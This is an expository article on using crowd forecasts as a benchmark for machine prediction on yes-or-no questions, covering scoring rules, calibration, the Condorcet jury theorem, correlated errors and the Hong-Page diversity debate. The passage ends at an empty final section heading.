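# The wisdom of crowds as a benchmark for machine prediction: majority votes and models on yes-or-no forecasts

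## Binary forecasts, crowds and how they are scored

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of many people's combined judgment to be more accurate than most of those people's individual judgments. Researchers use it as a benchmark for forecasting programs by combining a group's forecasts into one and checking whether a program does better. Most of these tests use yes-or-no questions because the answers are easy to check afterwards.

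A binary question is a forecasting question that resolves either yes or no. It usually names an event and a deadline. One example in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) is whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff of February 8, 2026. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) continually refresh the questions in their test set, *ForecastBench*. They take some from forecasting sites and use a template to generate others from data series. An example of a generated question is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date.

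On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities and build track records, administrators resolve each question according to its written criteria. They resolve it as Ambiguous if the facts stay unclear, and annul it if one of its key assumptions fails. Neither kind counts towards anyone's score, so accuracy figures from the site cover only the questions that administrators could settle under their written criteria.

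One person, a crowd or a model can forecast the answer to a yes-or-no question. The model may be anything from a formula with two inputs to a language model that searches the news. Each can give either a yes or no or a probability, which is converted to a yes or no using a cutoff, normally 0.5.

### Turning many forecasts into one

An aggregation rule is the formula that turns many forecasts into a single crowd forecast. Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3.

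- The majority vote is the answer that more than half of them favour. Three are above 0.5 and two below, so the crowd votes yes, 3–2.
- The mean is the sum divided by five: 2.8 / 5 = 0.56.
- The median is the middle value when the forecasts stand in order, here 0.6.

The vote, the median and the mean all lean towards yes here, but they can disagree. If the most confident person had said 0.55 instead of 0.9, the vote would still be 3–2 for yes and the median would be 0.55, but the mean would fall to 0.49 and lean towards no. Unlike the vote, the mean depends on how sure people are as well as which side they are on. With an odd number of forecasters and nobody at exactly 0.5, the median always agrees with the vote, because it is above 0.5 exactly when most of the forecasts are.

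Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares in an outcome, which Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* compares to a stock market for beliefs about future events. If a share pays $1 when the answer is yes and nothing otherwise, a price of 62 cents implies a probability of about 0.62. The price is also a crowd forecast, but people who stake more money have more influence on it. More elaborate rules for combining forecasts weight forecasters by their record or push the average away from 0.5, which is called extremizing.

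### Galton's ox

The best-known crowd in this literature is the visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth who paid sixpence each to estimate the dressed weight of a fat ox (the weight of its carcass after butchering). Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported that the 787 usable cards had a median of 1,207 lb against a true weight of 1,198 lb, an error of 0.8%. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, used the worksheets to correct the median to 1,208 lb and the true weight to 1,197 lb, which was also the mean of the estimates.

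Galton preferred the median because, he argued, a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Pearson (1924), in *Statistical Investigations*, records a sharper version of this objection, that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness."

When a crowd's guesses of a weight are averaged, a guess 50 lb too high cancels one 50 lb too low, and a crowd that misses by 1% has done well. A majority vote on a yes-or-no question is either right or wrong. Suppose the organisers had instead asked whether the ox would weigh more than 1,200 lb, and everyone had voted in line with their own card. The median guess was 1,208 lb, so more than half of the cards were above 1,200 lb and the majority would have voted yes. They would have been wrong, even though the mean of the same guesses was exactly right.

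In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) tested nearly 2,000 people using 1,000 questions on 50 topics. They took the crowd's answer to be the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for categorical ones. On a single question, the crowd scored around the 65th percentile of individuals. Over a topic's full set of 20 questions it reached about the 85th, because even the best individuals did poorly on some questions and the crowd was more consistent. Only five of the topics concerned future events, so the results are mostly evidence about knowledge and estimation. The jury theorem, a mathematical result about voting, covers whether a majority should beat its members on yes-or-no questions.

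### Accuracy, Brier scores and logarithmic scores

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the forecaster favoured the right side, however confidently. Li, Li and Cong (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 amount to the same yes-or-no prediction.

The Brier score does take account of it. Code the outcome *o* as 1 for yes and 0 for no, take the squared gap between the forecast *f* and the outcome, and average over all *N* questions:

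Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. In the five-person example, the mean forecast of 0.56 scores 0.19 if the event happens and 0.31 if it does not. The majority vote, treated as a probability of 1, scores 0 if the event happens and 1 if it does not.

Two forecasters who favour the same side on every question have the same accuracy, even if one always gives that side a probability of 0.55 and the other always gives it 0.95.

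| Questions right, out of 10 | Accuracy of both | Brier score, cautious | Brier score, bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0.2025 | 0.0025 |
| 6 | 60% | 0.2425 | 0.3625 |

The bold forecaster scores far better than the cautious one when both are always right, and far worse when both are right six times in ten. They score the same at 75% accuracy. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds give a more extreme example in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, where a forecaster says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that does not. This forecaster gets every direction right but has a Brier score of 0.24.

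The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. (Brier added up the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so the original scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice today's.) The algebra is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* and states *f*, the expected score is

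*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is zero only when *f* equals *p*. Forecasters therefore get the best average score by being honest, and a rule with this property is called proper. Some plausible-looking alternatives are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule that awards forecasters a score equal to the probability they gave to the actual outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, an honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, less than the 0.80 for a dishonest forecast of 5%.

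The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect score is 0 and all others are negative. It differs from the Brier score mainly in penalizing confident mistakes more heavily. A wrong forecast made with 99% confidence scores −4.6, one made with 99.9% scores −6.9, and one made with 100% scores minus infinity. The corresponding Brier scores, 0.980, 0.998 and 1, barely differ. If a majority vote is treated as a forecast of 0% or 100%, a single error makes its average logarithmic score minus infinity. Metaculus avoids this problem by restricting forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

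### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, about 70% of the events that a forecaster puts at 70% should happen. Brier checked this on 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, which is consistent with their forecasts, but only half the time when they put it at 80% or more.

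Good calibration is not enough by itself. Someone who states the base rate, the share of similar questions that resolve yes, for every question is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell one question from another. A standard decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy separates these matters:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error. Resolution measures how far the forecasts sort questions into groups with different outcome rates. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, and equals *b*(1 − *b*) for a base rate of *b*. Li and colleagues calculated all three for forecasts by Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, on questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved after its training data ended. Reliability was 0.012, resolution 0.034 and uncertainty 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. So the model was fairly well calibrated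 but weak at telling likely events from unlikely ones. It was a 2025 model that had only the question text and no search, so these results are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only that sorting. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a randomly chosen question that resolved yes a higher probability than a randomly chosen question that resolved no, with ties counting as half. If the yes questions got 0.8 and 0.4, and the no questions got 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Dividing every forecast by ten would leave the AUC unchanged but make the calibration much worse. A forecaster who gives every question the same probability always gets an AUC of 0.5.

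### Why a score needs something to stand against

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%, because there had been only 51 tornadoes.

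Accuracy was the wrong measure for such a rare event, and Finley did have some skill. Of his 100 tornado forecasts, 28 came true, although tornadoes occurred on fewer than 2% of all occasions. The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a measure that gives credit for this. It subtracts the false-alarm rate (72 of 2,752 occasions without a tornado) from the share of tornadoes correctly forecast (28 of 51). Finley scores 0.52 on this measure, while always forecasting "no" scores zero.

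The same arithmetic applies to any lopsided set of questions. With a base rate of 5%, forecasters who pay no attention to the questions get these results:

| Forecast on every question | Accuracy | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (probability 0) | 95% | 0.05 | minus infinity | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.0475 | −0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 50%, if a coin breaks the ties | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.5 |

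The last row does not depend on the base rate, because always forecasting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any set of binary questions. This is why forecasting papers so often quote 0.25 as the score of an uninformed forecast. That score is very easy to beat when most questions resolve the same way.

Sets of yes-or-no questions often lean toward one answer, partly because of how they were built. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindcast*, found that 2,851 of the 3,427 resolved Polymarket questions in their pool, or 83%, had resolved no. A model with 80% accuracy on that pool would do worse than one that always answered no. Before testing, they cut the set down to 106 yes and 110 no questions, on which always answering no gets 51%. Questions that a program writes from news articles lean toward yes, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model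 Forecasters*, because newspapers mostly report things that happened.

On Li and colleagues' later Polymarket questions, a constant forecast at the base rate had a Brier score of 0.216. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234, which is better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50% but worse than the base-rate forecast. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a modest improvement. The base-rate forecast has an unfair advantage because nobody knows the exact base rate of a set of questions beforehand, but having to guess it usually worsens the score only slightly. In Brier's rain example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and a constant forecast of 0.2 scores 0.22 in today's units, against 0.21 for the ideal 0.3.

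The base rate captures only part of how hard a set of questions is. Well-polled elections and coin flips might both resolve yes half the time, but a Brier score of 0.15 would be mediocre for the elections and extraordinary for the coin flips. People who choose their own questions can therefore look better or worse than they are, a problem that *An IRT forecasting model* raises about average Brier scores in general. The usual fix is to compare forecasters on the same questions. Metaculus does this with its Peer score, the average difference between one forecast's logarithmic score and everyone else's on that question.

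A crowd baseline is the crowd forecast against which researchers compare a model's accuracy. It helps account for question difficulty, because hard questions lower the crowd's score too and the gap between crowd and model remains informative. Li and colleagues did not include crowd forecasts in their comparison, so their results show that the Claude models had some predictive skill on the questions, but not how much better a forecaster could have done.

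## Why a majority can be right more often than its members

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how the reliability of a majority decision depends on the number of people voting. His result, the jury theorem, applies to any choice between two options when one of them is correct, so it covers a majority vote on a yes-or-no forecast as well as a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the premises in modern terms:

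- Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability *p*, and *p* is above 0.5.
- The votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right does not change the chance that another is.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For *n* voters it is

P(majority is right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

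where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648.

| Each voter is right with probability | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.98 |
| 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.633 | 0.84 |
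| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.247 | 0.02 |

A majority vote of eleven people who are each right 60% of the time would be right slightly more often than a model that is right 75% of the time. With nine such people, the vote would be right 73.3% of the time. If each person is right only 55% of the time, it takes about 45 people to match the model.

When each voter is right 60% of the time, a larger group does better because the added voters correct more mistakes than they introduce. Two voters added to one change the result only if both disagree with the first. They correct a mistake with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and overturn a right answer with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, is the gain from 0.600 to 0.648. In a larger group, two extra voters can change the result only when it was decided by one vote. The ratio of corrections to new mistakes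 is then *p* to 1 − *p*, here three to two, whatever the size of the group.

When *p*, each person's chance of being right, is below 0.5, every extra pair of people makes the majority worse, because it spoils more of the majority's answers than it corrects. A majority of 101 people who are each right 40% of the time is right only 2% of the time.

Real crowds usually gain much less from size than the table suggests, because forecasters who read the same news and polls tend to make the same mistakes.

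### Voters of unequal skill

The forecasters in a crowd are unlikely to be equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paroush proved in 1998 that the chance of the majority being right still approaches 1 as the crowd grows, if everyone's chance of being right exceeds 0.5 by at least some fixed margin. Others have shown that only the average chance has to exceed 0.5 by such a margin, so many voters can be wrong more often than right.

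To prove the result under the weaker condition, suppose that the average chance of being right is 0.5 + *ε*. The share of voters who are right then has a mean of 0.5 + *ε*, and because the votes are independent, its variance is at most 1/(4*n*). By Chebyshev's inequality, a general bound on how often a quantity strays far from its mean, the chance of a wrong majority is at most 1/(4*nε*²). With 1,000 voters and an average of 0.6, the bound is 2.5%, and the true chance is far smaller.

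The fixed margin is necessary because the majority's reliability can fall towards 0.5 if each new member's advantage over a coin flip shrinks fast enough as the group grows.

Condorcet's other conclusion, that a larger group is always better, does not always hold when members differ in skill. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because the majority is right only 79.2% of the time. If the three are right 80%, 70% and 70% of the time, their majority is right 82.6% of the time, more often than any of them alone. Adding less skilled members lowers the average skill but makes it easier for the group to outvote any one person's mistake, and either effect can be larger.

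In a small group, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the members' average accuracy is above 50%. For example, three independent voters who are right 95%, 30% and 30% of the time have an average accuracy of 51.7%, but their majority is right only 48.9% of the time.

### Averaging probabilities

There is a stronger result for probabilities, and it requires neither independence nor skill. Let *fᵢ* be the forecasts, *m* their mean and *o* the outcome. Each person's error splits into two parts:

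*fᵢ* − *o* = (*fᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *o*)

Square both sides and average over the forecasters. The cross term is 2(*m* − *o*) times the average of *fᵢ* − *m*, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives

Brier score of the mean = average individual Brier score − variance of the forecasts.

Suppose three people give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.16, which average 0.11. Their mean forecast is 0.7, which has a squared error of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. The difference, 0.02, is the variance of the three forecasts. If the event had not happened, the average squared error would have been 0.51 and that of the mean forecast 0.49, again a difference of 0.02.

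Variance cannot be negative, so the mean forecast never scores worse than the average of its members' scores, and it scores better whenever any members disagree. The same holds for the logarithmic score, although the gap is not the variance. In the example, the mean forecast has a logarithmic score of −0.357, while the three people's scores average −0.376.

The guarantee covers only the mean. If the forecasts are 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 and the event happens, the median of 0.2 scores 0.64, much worse than the members' average score of 0.43. The guarantee also doesn't extend to accuracy, since the mean can fall on the wrong side of 0.5 when most members are on the right side.

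### Average member, best member, outside model

A crowd can be more accurate than its average member, its best member or an outside forecaster such as a model. People often confuse these three claims, although evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

For averaged probabilities, the crowd always at least matches its average member on the Brier score. For votes even that can fail. In this example three people each get three questions out of five right:

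| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |
| B | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | 60% |
| C | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | 60% |
| Majority | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 40% |

The voters here make mistakes on the same questions more often than independent voters would. The Brier decomposition shows where the guarantee fails. If each vote counts as a forecast of 0 or 1, the average individual score is 0.40. The mean of the votes, which is the share voting yes, scores 0.27, as the decomposition implies. A majority vote rounds that share to 0 or 1. On the last three questions, rounding turns a 2–1 split into a confident mistake, which raises the score to 0.60.

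Beating the best member is harder, and on a single yes-or-no question the average of the members' probabilities cannot do it. Guesses of an ox's weight can be too high or too low, so their errors can cancel out. Errors in the probabilities are all in the same direction, because a probability cannot overshoot an outcome of 0 or 1. If the event happens, the member who gave the highest probability was closest, and the average cannot be higher than that.

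Over several questions, the mean forecast can beat the best member because different people are closest on different questions. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the other gave them 0.5 and 0.9. Each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.13, while the mean forecast of 0.7 on both events scores 0.09, which is better. In general, the mean beats the best member if the variance of the members' forecasts, averaged over the questions, is larger than the gap between the average member's score and the best member's.

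The best member is also easier to identify afterwards than beforehand. In a large crowd somebody will have had a lucky run, so if the majority was right less often than that person, this is weak evidence that anyone could have picked a better forecaster in advance.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) reviews earlier research and finds ample evidence that crowds beat their average member and some evidence that they beat their best members. Even the advantage over the average member can be small. In recent analyses of professional forecasts that Douven cites, a mean or median was often only modestly better than a forecaster picked at random. This is consistent with the algebra, since there is little variance to subtract when professionals agree closely.

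No theorem about a crowd can guarantee that the crowd beats an outside model, because the model can be arbitrarily good. But the decomposition shows how good a model must be to beat the crowd. If the average member scores 0.20 and the variance is 0.03, the crowd's mean forecast scores 0.17, so a model that scores 0.18 is better than the average member but worse than the crowd.

### Does diversity make a crowd accurate?

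The social scientist Scott Page calls the variance of a group's predictions its diversity. Under what he calls the diversity prediction theorem, the crowd's error equals the average error of its members minus this diversity. The theorem holds for estimates of any quantity, including the weight of an ox.

Recruiting people who disagree can make a crowd less accurate. Diversity and average error depend on the same forecasts, so a change that increases diversity will usually change the average error too. Suppose three people all give 0.6 to an event that happens. The crowd's error is 0.16 and its diversity is zero. If one of them switches to 0.9, diversity rises to 0.02 and the crowd's error falls to 0.09, because the mean has moved towards the outcome. If that person switches to 0 instead, diversity rises further, to 0.08, but the crowd's error rises to 0.36, because the mean has moved away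 from the outcome.

Romaniega (2023) makes this objection in general form in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. A crowd goes badly wrong when its average error is much larger than its diversity, and both can be large. Romaniega points out that Page made the mistake in a lecture, where he said that a crowd needs low diversity to go badly wrong.

Romaniega also points out that skill and diversity are not interchangeable. The crowd's error can never exceed the average error of its members, so making the members accurate enough guarantees an accurate crowd. Increasing diversity doesn't guarantee this. Diversity can't exceed the average error either, so a very diverse crowd must contain some very inaccurate people. Page has acknowledged this elsewhere, warning in a passage Romaniega quotes that choosing the three most diverse people makes even less sense than choosing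 the three most accurate.

The identity implies that if two crowds have equally accurate members on average, the one whose members disagree more has the more accurate mean. Disagreement is therefore useful among forecasters of similar skill, but this doesn't justify adding a bad forecaster for the sake of variety.

### Hong and Page's random teams

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made the bolder claim that "diversity trumps ability". Their evidence came from a search problem in which they placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated agent had three step lengths between 1 and 12, which it tried in turn, moving whenever a step led to a higher value and stopping when none did. In a team, each agent started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended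 when no agent could find a higher value.

Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best individual agents reached an average value of 92.56, and teams of ten random agents reached 94.53. When the agents could take steps of up to 20, the averages rose to 93.52 and 96.08, and the gap widened. The best agents tended to have similar step lengths and got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page added a theorem meant to explain the result, and Page later wrote that the claim was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

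The mathematician Abigail Thompson's *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) attacked both Hong and Page's theorem and their simulation. The theorem was false as stated, because it failed when two options had the same value. She argued that the corrected version was trivial because Hong and Page had assumed that the best agent sometimes fails to find the best option, and that some agent can improve on any other option. They also treated several copies of an agent as no better than one.

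Thompson illustrates the proof with six agents and a die, where each roll picks one agent. A random team picked by 50 rolls will almost certainly include all six agents. A team made of the 50 best agents from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best one. The "random" team wins because it contains the best agent and all the others. This has no bearing on an employer choosing among real applicants, because they are not copies of one another.

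Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but disputed that diversity explained it. She built teams with the highest possible diversity on Hong and Page's measure, and they all did worse than the median of 200 random teams. If diversity were the cause, they should have done better.

Defenders have answered some of these objections. Kuehn replied in 2017 that a tie-breaking rule is enough to repair the theorem. Romaniega objects that such a rule chooses between tied options without helping anyone find a better one. Assuming that somebody can always improve on the current option does repair the theorem, but it is close to assuming the conclusion. Hong and Page had already noted that the copies were an artefact of the simplified version they published, and that in the general version the best agents are merely similar. Romaniega answers that this similarity comes from the general version's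 assumption that the best agents cluster around the top one.

The simulation has held up better than the theorem. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated it with teams of nine, and the random team won on 97.6% of 1,000 landscapes. They also reject Thompson's argument from maximally diverse teams, because later work found diverse teams that regularly beat random ones. The disagreement may stem from how diversity was measured. Hong and Page compared step lengths position by position, so an agent with steps 5, 6 and 9 counted as completely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6. A team could therefore get the highest diversity score even if its members had few distinct steps among them.

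The more damaging finding by Grim and colleagues was that the "best" agents were lucky rather than expert. Because the values were completely random, success on one landscape did not carry over to the next. In one run, all nine of the best agents had step lengths of 4 and 12, and on the next two landscapes none of the best agents had either. Grim and colleagues then made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar values and an agent that did well on one landscape tended to do well on others. Under those conditions, teams of experts typically beat the more diverse teams.

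Ability and diversity also both matter in simpler models. In *Ability and Diversity of Skills* (2023), Geller and Misiurewicz gave two-person teams sets of partial skills, with no copies. With individual ability held fixed, teams whose skills overlapped less were more likely to succeed. Raising a member's ability also helped. In one of their examples, ability mattered more for easy problems and diversity mattered more for hard ones. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) simulates choices between two options, which is closer to forecasting, and also identifies conditions under which each factor matters more.

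The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson offers a modest defence of Hong and Page. He argues that their simulation, however artificial, is a counterexample to the idea that the best individuals always make the best team, as the fastest runners do in a relay.

Hong and Page's result is much weaker evidence about crowd forecasts, although Page extended the argument to prediction in *Making the Difference* (2007). Their agents can all recognise a better option when they reach it and never move to a worse one, so a weak member can't make the team's answer worse. Forecasters cannot check an answer until the question resolves. A weak member's forecast is averaged with everyone else's and can make the mean worse, as when one person's 0 pulled the mean of a crowd of three from 0.6 to 0.4.

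## Shared errors and misleading questions

Suppose 100,000 people vote on a yes-or-no question and each has a 51% chance of being right. If their votes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.99999999987. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) take this figure as a sign that the jury theorem's premises are flawed, because large electorates are plainly fallible. They blame the premise that votes are independent.

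Voters can lose their independence without talking to each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and stops them from communicating. The economists all read the same published figures, so if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the panel will be wrong. They have also learned the same theories. If these theories all treat the prices of certain credit default swaps (contracts that insure against a borrower's default) as nearly unrelated when they are not, the panel shares that mistake. Even the weather could lead them to make errors at the same time, if it gave them headaches and economists with headaches forecast badly.

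The economists' votes are still independent in a narrower sense. Once the figures, the theories and the weather are fixed, we learn nothing more about the other economists from finding that one is wrong. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, apply this idea to courtrooms and expert panels, where everyone judges from the same evidence. With more jurors, the majority vote more reliably reflects how people read that evidence, but the jury still has no more evidence than before. If the evidence would mislead most jurors in 10% of cases, even an enormous jury will be wrong about 10% of the time.

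### How many independent voters is a crowd worth?

Correlated errors are the tendency of forecasters to be wrong on the same questions. Let *p* be each voter's chance of being right, and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two voters' results, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The share of *n* voters who are right then has a variance of

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

With independent voters the second bracket equals 1. The correlated crowd therefore has the same variance as a smaller crowd of independent voters, whose size is the effective number:

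effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

If *ρ* is 0.1, a group of 11 voters is equivalent to 5.5 independent ones, and a group of 101 is equivalent to 9.2. The effective number of independent voters cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 10 here, however large the group is.

Krishna Ladha did much of the early work on crowds with correlated votes in the 1990s. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, he showed that shared information and other common causes typically make votes correlated even when jurors do not influence each other, and he proved jury theorems that assume much less than full independence. One of these theorems assumes that voters are interchangeable, in which case a very large majority can still be wrong.

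Correlation between voters does not always limit how accurate a growing crowd can become. The Chebyshev argument that proves the jury theorem for voters of unequal skill also gives an upper bound on the chance of a wrong majority, which is the variance of the share who are right divided by (*p* − 0.5)². If the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows, so does this bound. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves a more general result, in which a suitable voting rule converges on the correct answer as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small. This could happen if each new member shared sources with only a few of the others, but not if everybody read the same newspaper.

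### When a moderate crowd beats a large one

Votes are also correlated when the same questions mislead everyone. Suppose each voter is right with probability 0.7 on 70% of questions, and with probability 0.4 on the other 30%, where the obvious cues point to the wrong answer. The votes on any given question are independent. A single voter is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 61% of the time.

| Voters | Right on ordinary questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
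|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 61% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 72% |
| 21 | 97% | 17% | 73% |
| 101 | almost 100% | 2% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The majority is most accurate with 23 voters, at 73.4%, and its accuracy slowly falls as more voters are added. If each voter had instead had a 61% chance of being right on every question, independently of the others, a majority vote among 21 would have been right 85% of the time, and among 101, 99% of the time.

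To see why there is a peak, consider adding two voters to a crowd of 2*m* − 1. They matter only if the crowd was split by a single vote, and they change the chance of a right answer by

C(2*m* − 1, *m*) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]ᵐ × (2*p* − 1).

Adding voters raises the majority's accuracy on ordinary questions and lowers it on misleading ones. Weighted by how common each kind is, the gain is proportional to 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.21ᵐ and the loss to 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.24ᵐ. The gain starts out more than four times as large but shrinks faster, and from *m* = 12 the loss is larger. A majority of 23 voters already gets nearly all the ordinary questions right, so extra voters mostly reduce how often the majority is right by chance on misleading ones.

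The effective number formula overstates how many independent voters this crowd is worth. The correlation between two voters' results is 0.079, so the formula equates an unlimited crowd with 12.6 independent voters. But if 13 independent voters were each right 61% of the time, their majority would be right 79% of the time. The unlimited crowd's majority is right only 70% of the time, about the same as that of five independent voters. The estimate is too high because the formula measures only how much the share of right votes varies, and a majority's accuracy also depends on how often that share is below one half.

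Two crowds can have the same average accuracy and the same correlation but differ greatly in how accurate their majority votes become as they grow. Suppose the voters are right 51% of the time on 65% of the questions and 80% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is again about 61% and the correlation is again about 0.08. But no question misleads most of them, so the majority of a large enough crowd would be right on every question.

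Dietrich and Spiekermann's replacement for Condorcet's theorem allows for some misleading questions. It assumes a condition that they call a tendency to competence in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*. Questions on which voters are right with probability 0.7 must be at least as common as questions on which they are right with probability 0.3, and the same must hold for every other pair of probabilities equally far above and below 0.5. Under this condition, larger crowds are always more reliable, but their reliability approaches a limit below 1 if any questions are misleading.

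The worked example does not meet this condition, because 30% of its questions have a probability of 0.4 and none has 0.6. If the ordinary questions had a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the condition would hold, and the majority's accuracy would rise steadily from 54% for one voter towards the same 70%.

Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos argued for moderately sized crowds in *Smaller crowds outperform larger crowds and individuals in realistic task conditions* (2018), where the crowd faces a mixture of easy and difficult questions, as in the example. Kao and Couzin reached a similar conclusion in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) by modeling groups, such as animals choosing where to go, whose members can use several cues. Some cues look the same to every member, while others reach each member separately.

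A made-up case shows how a shared cue can hurt a large group. Suppose each person follows a newspaper headline 60% of the time and private information otherwise, and that the headline is right 65% of the time and the private information 75%. When the headline is right, each person is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. When it is wrong, only those using private information can be right, so the probability is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. Overall, one person is right 69% of the time and a majority of three 71%, but the majority of a very large crowd matches the headline and is right 65% of the time, less often than one person.

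I would not conclude from this that a crowd baseline should be small. The best size depends on the mix of questions, which nobody knows beforehand, and in the first example a crowd of the best size beats an unlimited one by only 3.4 percentage points.

### How often is the popular answer wrong?

The experiment by Simoiu and colleagues is useful for estimating how common misleading questions are, because nobody picked its 1,000 questions to mislead the crowd. For each of 50 topics, student volunteers compiled a large set of possible questions, such as the population of each country, and drew 20 at random. Twenty topics asked for numbers and thirty offered a choice of answers. The researchers collected over 100 answers to each question from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers could not see one another's answers.

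On the multiple-choice questions, the most popular answer was right 72% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The other 28% of questions were not necessarily misleading, because if nobody knows anything about a question with four options, the most popular answer will usually be wrong by chance.

The crowd's rank among individuals was lower on these questions than on the numerical ones, at the 60th percentile on average against the 66th. Part of the gap comes from how Simoiu and colleagues handled ties. Everyone who picks the right option shares the same rank, so on an easy question that 90 of 100 people get right, the crowd can rank no higher than about the 55th percentile. Ties are rarer when people are ranked over a whole topic, and there the crowd's rank was much higher and about the same for both kinds of question.

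The crowd ranked higher over a whole topic than on single questions, and the gain was larger when the topic had no real experts. When people estimated retail prices, those who did well on one question often did badly on the next, and the crowd rose 32 percentile points and beat nearly everyone. Some people were consistently good at estimating the populations of countries, and the crowd rose only 13 points on that topic. A high rank over a set of questions may therefore mean that the crowd is good, or just that none of its members is reliably better than the others. This matters if the crowd is a benchmark for a machine, because a machine could be consistently good at a subject in which no member of the crowd is.

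### Does a larger majority mean a safer answer?

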